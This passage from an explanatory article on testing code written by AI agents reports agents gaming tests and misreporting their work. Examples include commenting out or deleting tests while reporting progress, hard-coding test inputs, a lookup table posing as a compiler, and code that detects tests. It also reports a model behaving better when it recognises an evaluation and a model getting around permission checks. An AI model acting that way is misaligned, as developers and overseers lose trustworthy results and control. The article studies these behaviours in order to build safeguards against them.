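The TDD solutions had far fewer tests but caught about as many planted faults, a result more favourable to TDD than the rankings. On the small task, their suites of 20 and 21 tests caught slightly more faults than the others' suites of 58 and 61. On the larger task, 21 or 22 tests did nearly as well as 69 or 74. Opus counted the small number of tests against the TDD solutions, but a person who has to read the tests might prefer the shorter suites. In Luu's trial, however, the TDD instruction doubled the number of tests. The same instruction can evidently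 lead to quite different behaviour, depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt.

TDD sessions used 8.5 times as many tokens as the others on the small task, 3.0 times as many on the medium one and 4.9 times as many on the larger one. These figures overstate the difference in cost. An agent's program resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and the count includes that repeated text, most of which is cheap because the provider has stored it. Böckeler didn't record the actual cost.

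She has stopped asking agents to write tests first. She thinks watching a test fail proves little if nobody checks why it failed, and some agents in her experiment skipped or faked that step. She now uses mutation testing to find weak tests, and automatic code analysis and regular reviews of the code's structure to keep it easy to change. This is reasonable on cost alone, though five small batches can't rule out a modest benefit from TDD.

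### Asking for more test files, or none

The third trial used bugs and feature requests in existing software. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first 3,000 came from six models given the standard prompt, which advises the agent to test edge cases but doesn't say how.

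The models differed widely in how often they wrote new test files. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of its runs and resolved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. This comparison can't show that writing tests is useless, because the two models differ in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved the most issues, 74.4%, and wrote test files in 83.6% of its runs.

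A better comparison changes the instruction and keeps the model the same. In another 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file and two others not to write any. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of issues resolved, in percentage points.

| Model and new instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Interval | Input tokens |
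|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved issues is statistically significant, but the token savings for Kimi and DeepSeek are significant and large. Test files may still affect how many issues get resolved. Both models resolved slightly fewer without them, and the interval for Kimi allows for a loss of more than six percentage points, which would matter to most teams.

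GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because, with the new instruction, it resolved 27 issues that it had previously failed to resolve and failed on 27 that it had previously resolved. Chen and colleagues ran each model only once per issue and instruction, so some of these changes would probably have happened without the new instruction. Some runs also used different versions of the agent program, which adds to the uncertainty.

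In tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, they contained about 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions. The agent was mostly using the files to see how the program behaved, which it can do equally well with a one-line command. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests, so the trial measured only the benefit of extra files. Agents that do no testing at all might do much worse.

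Earlier trials had similar results. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test first, its success rate barely changed, and in the TDAD trial a small model resolved 31% of issues with or without TDD instructions. The evidence suggests fairly consistently that a general instruction to test does little to help an unsupervised agent on a single task.

### What the trials didn't test

None of the trials included tests written by a person. In *I don't write code anymore*, Jason McCreary (2026), a developer with 25 years' experience, recalls writing the tests himself in early 2026. He wrote one for the normal case and several for cases that should fail, then told the agent to make them pass. This meant that he chose the expected results, which an instruction to "use TDD" can't ensure.

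By spring, the agent was writing the tests, and McCreary reviewed them before it wrote the code. The trials had no such review either. A reviewer who knew the format might have spotted a palindrome in Luu's trial and rejected the weak tests before the agent wrote the decoder. McCreary now leaves the tests, the code and the review to AI. He is happy with the result but gives no figures for any stage.

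The trials were also short. Luu and Böckeler started with empty projects, and in the study by Chen and colleagues each run ended with one patch. A regression test may prove useful months later, when another agent changes the same code, and a trial that stops at the first version can't measure that. A useful experiment would run Cuadron and Gupta's series of 20 requests with no testing instruction, with TDD, and with a person who spends ten minutes on the tests before each change, and then compare the number of regressions and the cost.

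Until somebody runs such an experiment, the results are a reason to expect little from two words in a prompt, but not to stop writing bug-exposing tests or checking the expected results before an agent starts.

### Setting up the tests and correcting the agent

Luu gets better results by spending a few minutes having the agent set up a reasonable test structure, reviewing the result, and typing a few more sentences to correct it. After that, agents can add to the structure without much supervision. This is his experience on other projects and wasn't part of the trial, but other developers report much the same.

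The programmer Jamie Brandon asked agents on one project for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. Several models wrote ordinary tests but claimed they were snapshot tests. On another project, he moved the tests into a separate package and put two rules in the agents' instruction file: keep all tests in that package, and don't change the program's public interface. The agents then wrote reasonable tests of the whole program. Tests in a separate package have to use the program from outside, as its users do, so the structure itself discouraged tests of the inner workings.

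In *My Agent Skill for Test-Driven Development*, Swett, whose company sells a service for running tests, argues for guiding agents through TDD. He finds that without guidance, agents write vague, overcomplicated and often pointless tests. His skill tells the agent to list the specifications first, turn each into a test, and write only enough code to pass it. Listing all the specifications at the start might avoid the problem in Böckeler's experiment, where the first test determined the design. However, Swett doesn't compare his results with those of an agent without the skill.

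For `split_bill`, the first instruction could look like this:

```text
Run the tests with "pytest". Put new tests in tests/test_bills.py.
Don't edit check_shares or change the arguments of split_bill.
Before writing code, list the mistakes you think are likely. For each one,
give a bill that a mistaken version would split wrongly.
Write one property-based test with Hypothesis and check_shares.
Count how many generated bills leave two or more cents over.
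Then stop and show me the list, the test and the count.
```

Each line asks for something that a person can check. The list shows whether the agent has understood the requirement. The count shows whether the generator reaches the difficult bills. Hypothesis can produce it if the earlier `test_any_bill` starts with a call to the library's `event` function:

```python
    event(f"two or more left over: {total_cents % people >= 2}")
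```

With the option `--hypothesis-show-statistics`, pytest then prints the percentage of bills in each category. If the agent had limited the groups to one or two people, the printout would show no bills with two or more cents left over, and a reviewer could tell the agent to use groups of up to 30 people. A reviewer who saw only that the test passed would have no reason to ask for this change.

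For a larger program, checking how far a sample of the generated inputs gets through the code helps. Luu finds that a fuzzer written by an agent usually exposes real bugs within minutes but misses basic kinds of input that even a hurried person would include. Agents are also poor at combining conditions that cause trouble only together, such as an empty file and an unusual setting. The person therefore has to say which conditions to vary and which to combine. For a first attempt, it is good enough to tell the agent to find risky code and use fuzzing to check the rules that code should obey.

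The agent can also try the program directly. Willison has agents run small pieces of code by hand or use a web page as a visitor would, and finds that this often reveals problems the automated tests missed. A new test can then cover each problem.

Corrections are more likely to last if they are saved in the project, not just the conversation. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, recommends turning each mistake into a test, a shared setting or a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work. An agent may ignore an instruction to use mutation testing, as most did in Luu's trial, but it can't merge a change if the server runs the mutation tool and blocks changes that leave too many faults undetected. The threshold should allow for mutants that no test can or should kill. Osmani also wants the checks to be fast and to give the same result every time,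 because an agent may learn to retry unreliable checks until they pass.

A test structure also needs new information from outside, since neither the person nor the agent will think of everything. Luu built a system at work that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. For each bug, it also tries to extend the tests to catch the same bug again and perhaps related ones. He hasn't managed to build a loop in which agents keep improving the tests without feedback from people or the running software.

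## When an agent passes the tests without doing the work

An agent can make a test suite pass without meeting the requirement. It may edit, skip or delete the tests, which is called test tampering. It may write code that works only for the inputs the tests use. Or it may try to meet the requirement, miss part of it, and still pass because no test covers that part. The agent's report that all tests pass looks the same in each case.

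### Deleted tests, special cases and honest mistakes

In o11ycast's *Ep. #80, Augmented Coding with Kent Beck*, Beck, a programmer known for his work on TDD, recalls an agent that commented out a number of tests and reported progress as usual. He wasn't looking at its changes often enough and doesn't know how long he missed the problem. He compares such progress reports to a press release. *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025), based on another interview, mentions that he also has trouble stopping agents from deleting tests to make them "pass". An edited test isn't proof of tampering, though, because an old test has to change when the requirement does.

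Protecting the test files wouldn't prevent the following version of `split_bill`:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    if (total_cents, people) == (100, 3):
        return [34, 33, 33]
    return [total_cents // people] * people
```

It passes the two oldest tests and the test that checks whether three people's shares of 100 cents sum to 100. But the shares for the table of seven would still total two cents less than the $86.40 bill. The special case is recognizable because its condition repeats a test's input, even though the requirement doesn't single out 100 cents and three people. A special case is fine if the requirement calls for it, such as a clear error message for a group of zero.

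The earlier version that gives all the leftover cents to the first person passes the same three tests. It doesn't single out any test's input, so it looks like an honest mistake. Both versions fail a hidden test with 100 cents and six people, so somebody has to read the code to tell them apart. This is worth doing because an agent that overlooked a rule may need only the missing test case, but one that wrote a special case for a test may respond to another test with another special case.

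Training may encourage shortcuts, since developers often reward coding models when the tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automatic review of one model's runs on training tasks. The review found signs of tampering with the tests in 3.7% of runs, tampering with the software that runs the tests in 8.3%, and fitting code to the visible tests in 30%. These runs succeeded less often than average, possibly because agents resort to shortcuts when stuck. The Qwen Team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored how the model reached its solutions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

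### The gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate an agent's success. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run any number of times. Another 93 tests, on average, stay hidden until the end. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might check only that it can join two tables, while a hidden test also groups the joined rows and filters the groups.

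The measure is a simple subtraction:

```text
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all passed almost every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which attempts to develop further.

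The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, so its "compiler" looked up answers without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program running the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher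 on the visible tests. A team that generates several patches and automatically keeps the one that passes the most tests runs the same risk.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", a term for getting a high score without achieving the intended goal. But their examples suggest that most of the gap comes from unfinished work. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and never connected the parts. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

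Even honest work can be expected to show some gap, because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose a program gets each feature right 95% of the time and the errors are independent. A test that needs four features at once will pass only 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points without any gaming. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either. Some of the compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

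Zhao and colleagues also ran their SpecBench tests on the C compiler from Carlini's project, which agents had built without access to those tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its original tests didn't cover, so it makes little sense to call this gaming.

If the gap mostly reflects missing work, adding visible tests for combined features should reduce it. For one database task, such tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9, though this task has only 11 hidden tests, so each counts for nine points. But the gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. More tests can show an agent what is missing, but they don't help much if the agent can't build it.

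The gap is still a useful warning, because a wrong answer is just as bad for a database's users whether it comes from a shortcut or an oversight. But reviewers have to read the individual programs to tell whether an agent acted in bad faith.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of this ambiguity by giving agents tests that contradict the requirement. Their benchmark has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified and 103 based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. It either changed one expected result to a wrong one or added an assertion that contradicts an existing one. For `split_bill`, the altered test might look like this:

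```python
def test_impossible():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
    assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

No ordinary list of shares can satisfy both assertions. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the altered tests failed on both the old code and the developers' fix. They told the agents to give the specification priority, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had broken at least one of these instructions, so the ideal pass rate was 0%.

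GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected the tests or behaved differently when they ran. The table shows how often three models passed the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
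|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions and a way to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% | much smaller effect |

The wording of the prompt mattered even more on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory assertions. Every version prohibited editing the tests, and the strictest also told the agent to stop at a faulty test and not to tailor the code to it. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the tasks with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest, while o3 went from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording didn't significantly affect performance on the original problems.

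Across all the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the pass rate on impossible tasks, which an agent can pass only dishonestly, from 33% to 38%.

These figures don't measure how often agents game tests in everyday work, where tests seldom contradict the requirement so openly. Some passes may have been misunderstandings. In one Django task, the requirement was to replace outdated option names, but the altered test expected the value under an old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that it was keeping the code compatible with older versions. A developer might reason the same way, although the result contradicted the requirement. Milder conflicts occur in ordinary projects because agents often write over-strict tests. An agent faced with such a test can likewise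 either report the problem or change the code to fit the test.

### Rates for newer models

The models in that study are from 2025. Some newer figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45% of them, or 37.5% when the prompt discouraged it, compared with 37.5% and 20% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the new model as less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

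An outside test from November 2026 found lower rates for the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt agents to take shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 took them in about 30% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%. On one task, however, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported which numbers its code used, which at first made its shortcuts look like grading errors. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

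If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer's figures may understate how often it misbehaves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits also cover much more than coding.

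These tests use different tasks and definitions, so their rates don't form a trend, but they show that shortcuts were still common enough in 2026 to justify precautions. A team can get a more relevant figure by adding an impossible test to a copy of its own codebase, giving the agent a routine task, and checking whether the agent reports the conflict.

### Pushing for a higher score

Users can make gaming more likely by asking only for a better result. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested 13 models on 34 tasks, such as predicting house prices or identifying dog breeds. The agent's program was scored on a "public" set of examples, whose answers were in the agent's workspace. A simulated user reported the score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers also scored each program on a private set that the agent couldn't see.

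Agents took a shortcut in 403 of 1,326 runs by copying the public answers or training on them. The rate was 61% for GPT models and 27% for Claude models, while DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models rarely did this. A language model identified these runs. People checked a sample of its judgements and found that it had missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

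Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the user's messages, using four models on three tasks. The last column ranks the programs by their best private result, with 1 as the highest.

| Tone | Example | Shortcut by round 5 | Average first shortcut | Private rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | "Please try another clean improvement." | 25.0% | Round 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | "Beat the current best." | 58.3% | Round 8.2 | 0.44 |
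| Insistent | "This still is not enough!!!" | 75.0% | Round 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | Insults and swearing | 41.7% | Round 12.2 | 0.31 |

Polite messages produced the best private results. With only 12 runs for each tone, the exact order of the others is uncertain.

The instructions mattered at least as much. With the standard prompt, all 12 runs used the shortcut. A reminder that the public answers were for evaluation, not training, reduced this to nine runs, and an explicit ban reduced it to one. In one task, after the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its output. A request to "make the tests pass" has a similar weakness, so it is better to ask the agent to meet the requirement and to prohibit the shortcut by name.

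In this study, stronger models generally used shortcuts more often, but in SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. This is probably because the two studies measure different things. A stronger model leaves less work unfinished, which reduces the SpecBench gap, but it may also be better at finding shortcuts.

In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Beck argues that agents delete tests or fake an implementation when a large restructuring gets stuck halfway. He suggests keeping the old and new versions side by side and running the tests after every small step. This means maintaining both for a while, but the tests never have to stay broken for long.

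### Safeguards and their costs

A one-line instruction in the prompt can ban edits to the tests. Beck's standing instructions in *Persistent Prompting* (2025) include a rule about deleting tests, so he doesn't have to keep repeating it. But the agents in ImpossibleBench had such a rule too, and many broke it. Giving the agent's account read-only access to the test files is more reliable. The server can also restore the approved copies before the final run. The protection should cover shared helpers such as `check_shares` and the settings that determine which tests run.

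In ImpossibleBench, read-only tests worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only tests don't prevent an agent from adding special cases to the code just to pass them. They also stop the agent from updating tests that are out of date, so a person has to make those changes or temporarily unlock particular files. The agent needs a separate folder for any new tests it writes. The permissions also have to work, because Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task.

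Another option is to have one agent write the tests and another write the code. In the o11ycast interview, Beck imagines one agent that tries things out, a second that keeps adding test cases and rejecting bad attempts, and a third that keeps track of the overall goal. The agent that writes the tests then gains nothing by making them easy. Beck described this as an idea he wanted to try, and none of the studies above compares it with using a single agent. Using separate agents takes more tokens and slows down corrections, since the coding agent has to ask for a change to a faulty test. Two agents that run the same model may also misread the task in the same way. Separating the agents helps little if the coding agent can still edit the tests.

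Held-out tests, which run only after the agent has finished, are the best protection against special cases. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. So it makes sense to show the agent some tests and hide others. For `split_bill`, the visible tests could include 100 cents split among three people, and the hidden ones 100 cents split among six. Hidden tests should check only what the requirement specifies, or legitimate solutions will fail them. They also take time to write, and a test is no longer hidden once the agent has used it to revise its code.

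A property-based test offers some of the same protection with little extra work. The agent can read the rule in `test_any_bill`, but with totals up to 100,000 cents and groups of up to 30, there are about three million possible bills, far too many for it to write a special case for each. The final run should use a new random seed so that the agent hasn't seen the inputs.

Agents also need a permitted way to report that a test is wrong. In ImpossibleBench, this option greatly reduced gaming by GPT-5 and o3, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The cost is that the agent sometimes stops on a task it could have finished, and somebody has to answer its question. The instruction for the bill splitter could be:

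```text
Meet the written requirement for split_bill. Don't edit existing tests.
Don't write code that applies only to inputs from the tests.
If a test contradicts the requirement, stop. Name the test, quote the
sentence it contradicts and give the result you think is right.
```

The last safeguard is to flag every test that the agent has changed, skipped or removed. In a Python project, three commands find most of them:

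```text
git diff main -- tests/ conftest.py pyproject.toml
pytest --collect-only -q
pytest -rsx
```

The first command shows every changed line in the tests and their settings. The second lists the names of all the tests, for comparison with the same list from before the change. The third shows which tests were skipped or allowed to fail during the run. A commented-out test doesn't count as skipped, but its name is missing from the new list. A loosened assertion shows up only in the first command's diff. The commands take little effort to set up, but they also flag legitimate changes, which someone has to examine.

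Beck would like a second agent to report what really changed. That could save reading time, but it shouldn't replace the commands. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to look for cheating, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. They sometimes missed cheating that came with a plausible excuse, such as the compatibility excuse in the Django task.

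Asking an agent to review its own work is even less dependable. In earlier experiments, Zhao and colleagues had agents improve programs and check for signs of gaming whenever the visible score rose. The share of runs with a better visible score but no real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on a benchmark of program speed. On a benchmark of scheduling, packing and similar problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

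## Reviewing the diff with the tests as evidence

Once an agent's change has passed its tests, somebody still has to decide whether to merge it. This decision now holds up many teams.

### Why review is the limit

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said developers opened at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Reviews had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%. These figures are respondents' impressions rather than measurements, and the sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI review tool.

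*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in work records from 718 companies up to March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a task-tracking program, where an issue counts as resolved once the code is in use. That number didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues hadn't become bigger either, judging by how long a model predicted each would take.

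Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. According to a French news report on the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage de logiciels*, review time rose 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled. All these estimates assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that the gains from AI shrink at the stages where people do the work.

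Some teams spend less time on review after adopting agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 codebases before and after agents arrived, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in codebases without agent activity, so the agents probably weren't the cause. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports figures from the vendor Faros AI. As teams used more AI, the median review took over five times as long, but the number of pull requests merged with no review also rose by 31%.

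Some companies deliberately increase the review load. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, describe a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Engineers can get closer to such a target by approving each other's changes without reading them properly.

### Making the diff reviewable

A reviewer can review a diff much faster if every line in it serves the same purpose. Suppose the pull request that fixes the lost cents in `split_bill` also changes how the receipt page formats dollars. The reviewer has to work out which lines belong to which change, and the team can't undo one without the other.

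The agent should also commit the failing test before the fix, so that the history of the pull request looks like this:

```text
1. Add a failing test for leftover cents            tests/test_bills.py
2. Give each leftover cent to a different person    bills.py
```

The reviewer can check out the first commit, run the test and see it fail. One drawback is that the first commit fails the suite, which gets in the way of tools that search the history for the commit that introduced a bug. The team can avoid this by combining the two commits when it merges the change. If the agent has put everything in one commit, the reviewer can still put the old code back temporarily:

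```text
git restore --source=main bills.py
pytest tests/test_bills.py
git restore bills.py
```

Schmalbach, in *The AI Coding Era Makes Boring Tests More Valuable*, recommends this check for bug fixes and other changes in behaviour. Some useful tests should pass on the old code, such as those that record current behaviour before a refactoring. A test for a new function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist, so its failure shows very little.

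Refactoring should go in its own commit or pull request, and the existing tests should pass before and after it with the same expected results. If the agent has changed an expected result in a refactoring commit, something is wrong. The reviewer can't rely on this check when a commit combines refactoring with a fix.

Unrelated edits are risky as well as distracting. In the study of over-editing described earlier, agents' own tests missed most of the faults planted in unnecessary edits. Schmalbach reports that FrontierCode, a benchmark for coding agents, scores the scope of a patch separately, based on which files it touches, how long it is and whether the edits belong together.

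It therefore helps to state the limits before the agent starts:

```text
Fix the lost cents in split_bill and nothing else.
Change only bills.py and tests/test_bills.py.
Commit the failing test first, then the fix.
If the fix needs another file, stop and explain why.
List any other problems you notice, but don't fix them.
```

The server can enforce the second line by comparing the output of `git diff --name-only main` with the permitted files. A limit on the number of changed lines is less useful because the agent may meet it by leaving out tests. Some changes also have to be large. Renaming a function across 200 files has a single purpose, and splitting it into 20 pull requests would make it harder to review.

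### A reading order

Most review tools list the files in a diff alphabetically, which is rarely the best order to read them in. A better order is:

1. Changed old tests. An edit here can hide a regression, and there are usually few of them.
2. New tests. They show what the change is supposed to do, and the reviewer can compare that with the requirement before seeing how the agent did it.
3. The code.
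4. Whatever no test covers. This includes new lines that no test runs and other parts of the program that use the changed code.

Schmalbach, who is developing his own coding agent, also advises reading the tests first, though he has no measurements to support this. The main argument for this order is that a reviewer who reads the code first may accept the interpretation of the requirement that the code implements, and then check the tests against that interpretation.

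Suppose an agent without the instructions above submits this fix for `split_bill`:

```diff
--- a/bills.py
+++ b/bills.py
 def split_bill(total_cents, people):
-    return [total_cents // people] * people
+    if people == 0:
+        return []
+    base, extra = divmod(total_cents, people)
+    return [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (people - extra)
--- a/tests/test_bills.py
+++ b/tests/test_bills.py
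 def test_three_people():
-    assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
+    assert sum(split_bill(90, 3)) == 90
+
+def test_leftover_cents():
+    check_shares(split_bill(100, 3), 100, 3)
+    check_shares(split_bill(8640, 7), 8640, 7)
```

All the tests pass. The reviewer starts near the bottom of the diff, with the old test that the agent changed. The new assertion accepts a split of 90, 0 and 0 cents, which the old one rejected. The old one wasn't too strict, because three shares of 30 cents are the only split of 90 cents that follows the rule. The agent had no reason to change the assertion and should restore it.

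The new test is the one written earlier for this bug, and it accepts any split that follows the rule. It fails on the old code with `assert 99 == 100`, which matches the complaint.

The last two lines of the code are right. `extra` is always smaller than the number of people, so nobody gets more than one additional cent. The reviewer should also check whether the codebase already has a function that divides money, since no test will fail if the agent has written a second one.

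None of the tests uses a group of zero people, so none reaches `return []`. Nobody asked for the two lines that handle this case, and they make the code worse. The old version stopped with an error when a bill of 100 cents had no one to pay it, but the new one returns an empty list without assigning the 100 cents to anyone. The agent should remove both lines and report that the requirement doesn't cover empty groups.

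The reviewer then searches for code that calls `split_bill`. Until now, all the shares were equal, so another page could safely show the first share with the words "each person pays". After the fix, that page would show 34 cents each for three people. The diff doesn't include the page, and a test that replaces `split_bill` with a mock wouldn't catch the mistake.

### What the agent should attach

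An agent can easily write a long pull request description that tells the reviewer little. Awan found that descriptions became 76.8% longer after developers began working with agents. The reviewer most needs an account of the evidence. Wu and colleagues propose a five-part record for judging whether a patch is correct. They designed it for research on repair tools, but it also suits a pull request.

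| Part of the record | What to state | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote each test, when, and whether the agent saw the test or its result | Treating a test that guided the agent as independent evidence |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests check | Assuming that a passing suite covers everything |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | Trusting results that the agent copied from its own code |
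| Execution integrity | Commands, versions, skipped tests, errors and timeouts | Mistaking an incomplete run for a full pass |
| Label adjudication | Who settled any doubtful cases, how, and what is still open | Overlooking an open question because the tests pass |

For the corrected version of the fix, the record could read:

```text
Where the tests came from
  The agent wrote test_leftover_cents from the bug report before the fix
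  and ran it while working. The two older tests are unchanged.
  The server ran test_any_bill once, after the agent had finished.
What they cover
  Any bill up to $1,000 for 1 to 30 people, including the reported bill.
  Not covered: refunds, and the receipt page with real shares.
Who decided the expected results
  The restaurant set the rule: shares sum to the total and differ by at
  most one cent. The owner of the billing code approved check_shares.
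What ran
  Old code, test_leftover_cents: failed, "assert 99 == 100".
  New code, full suite: 212 passed, 0 failed, 1 skipped (payment service).
What is unresolved
  A group of zero people still causes a division error. The requirement
  doesn't say what should happen.
```

The reviewer can use the note on what the tests leave out to decide what to check by hand. For example, they could try a refund by running `split_bill(-100, 3)`. It returns −33, −33 and −34, which follows the rule, so they can confirm that case in a few seconds and suggest a test for it.

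Wu and colleagues point out that strong evidence in one of the five parts doesn't make up for a weakness in another, so the parts can't be added up into a single score. For example, a thousand passing tests provide little evidence if their expected results came from the code being tested.

The agent shouldn't be the only source for the section on what ran, since agents sometimes report false results. The server should fill in that section or link to its own log. The server also has to parse the results correctly. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which fixing the test-log parser changed the verdict on 79 patches.

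Nobody has yet shown that such a record saves reviewers time, and Wu and colleagues say this needs testing. A change to a button's wording needs only one sentence and a link to the test results.

### What passing tests leave to the reviewer

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests for these tasks, which it hadn't seen, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

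Only four of the 15 patches had passed the developers' tests. One of them still got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or types. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the code, based on only four patches.

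A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR adjusted the results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

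Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing patches. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More of the rejected patches from the newer Claude models had only the second kind of problem.

Unlike a human developer, each agent had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which made the task harder than everyday work. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the task easier. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. METR expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems, and doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do.

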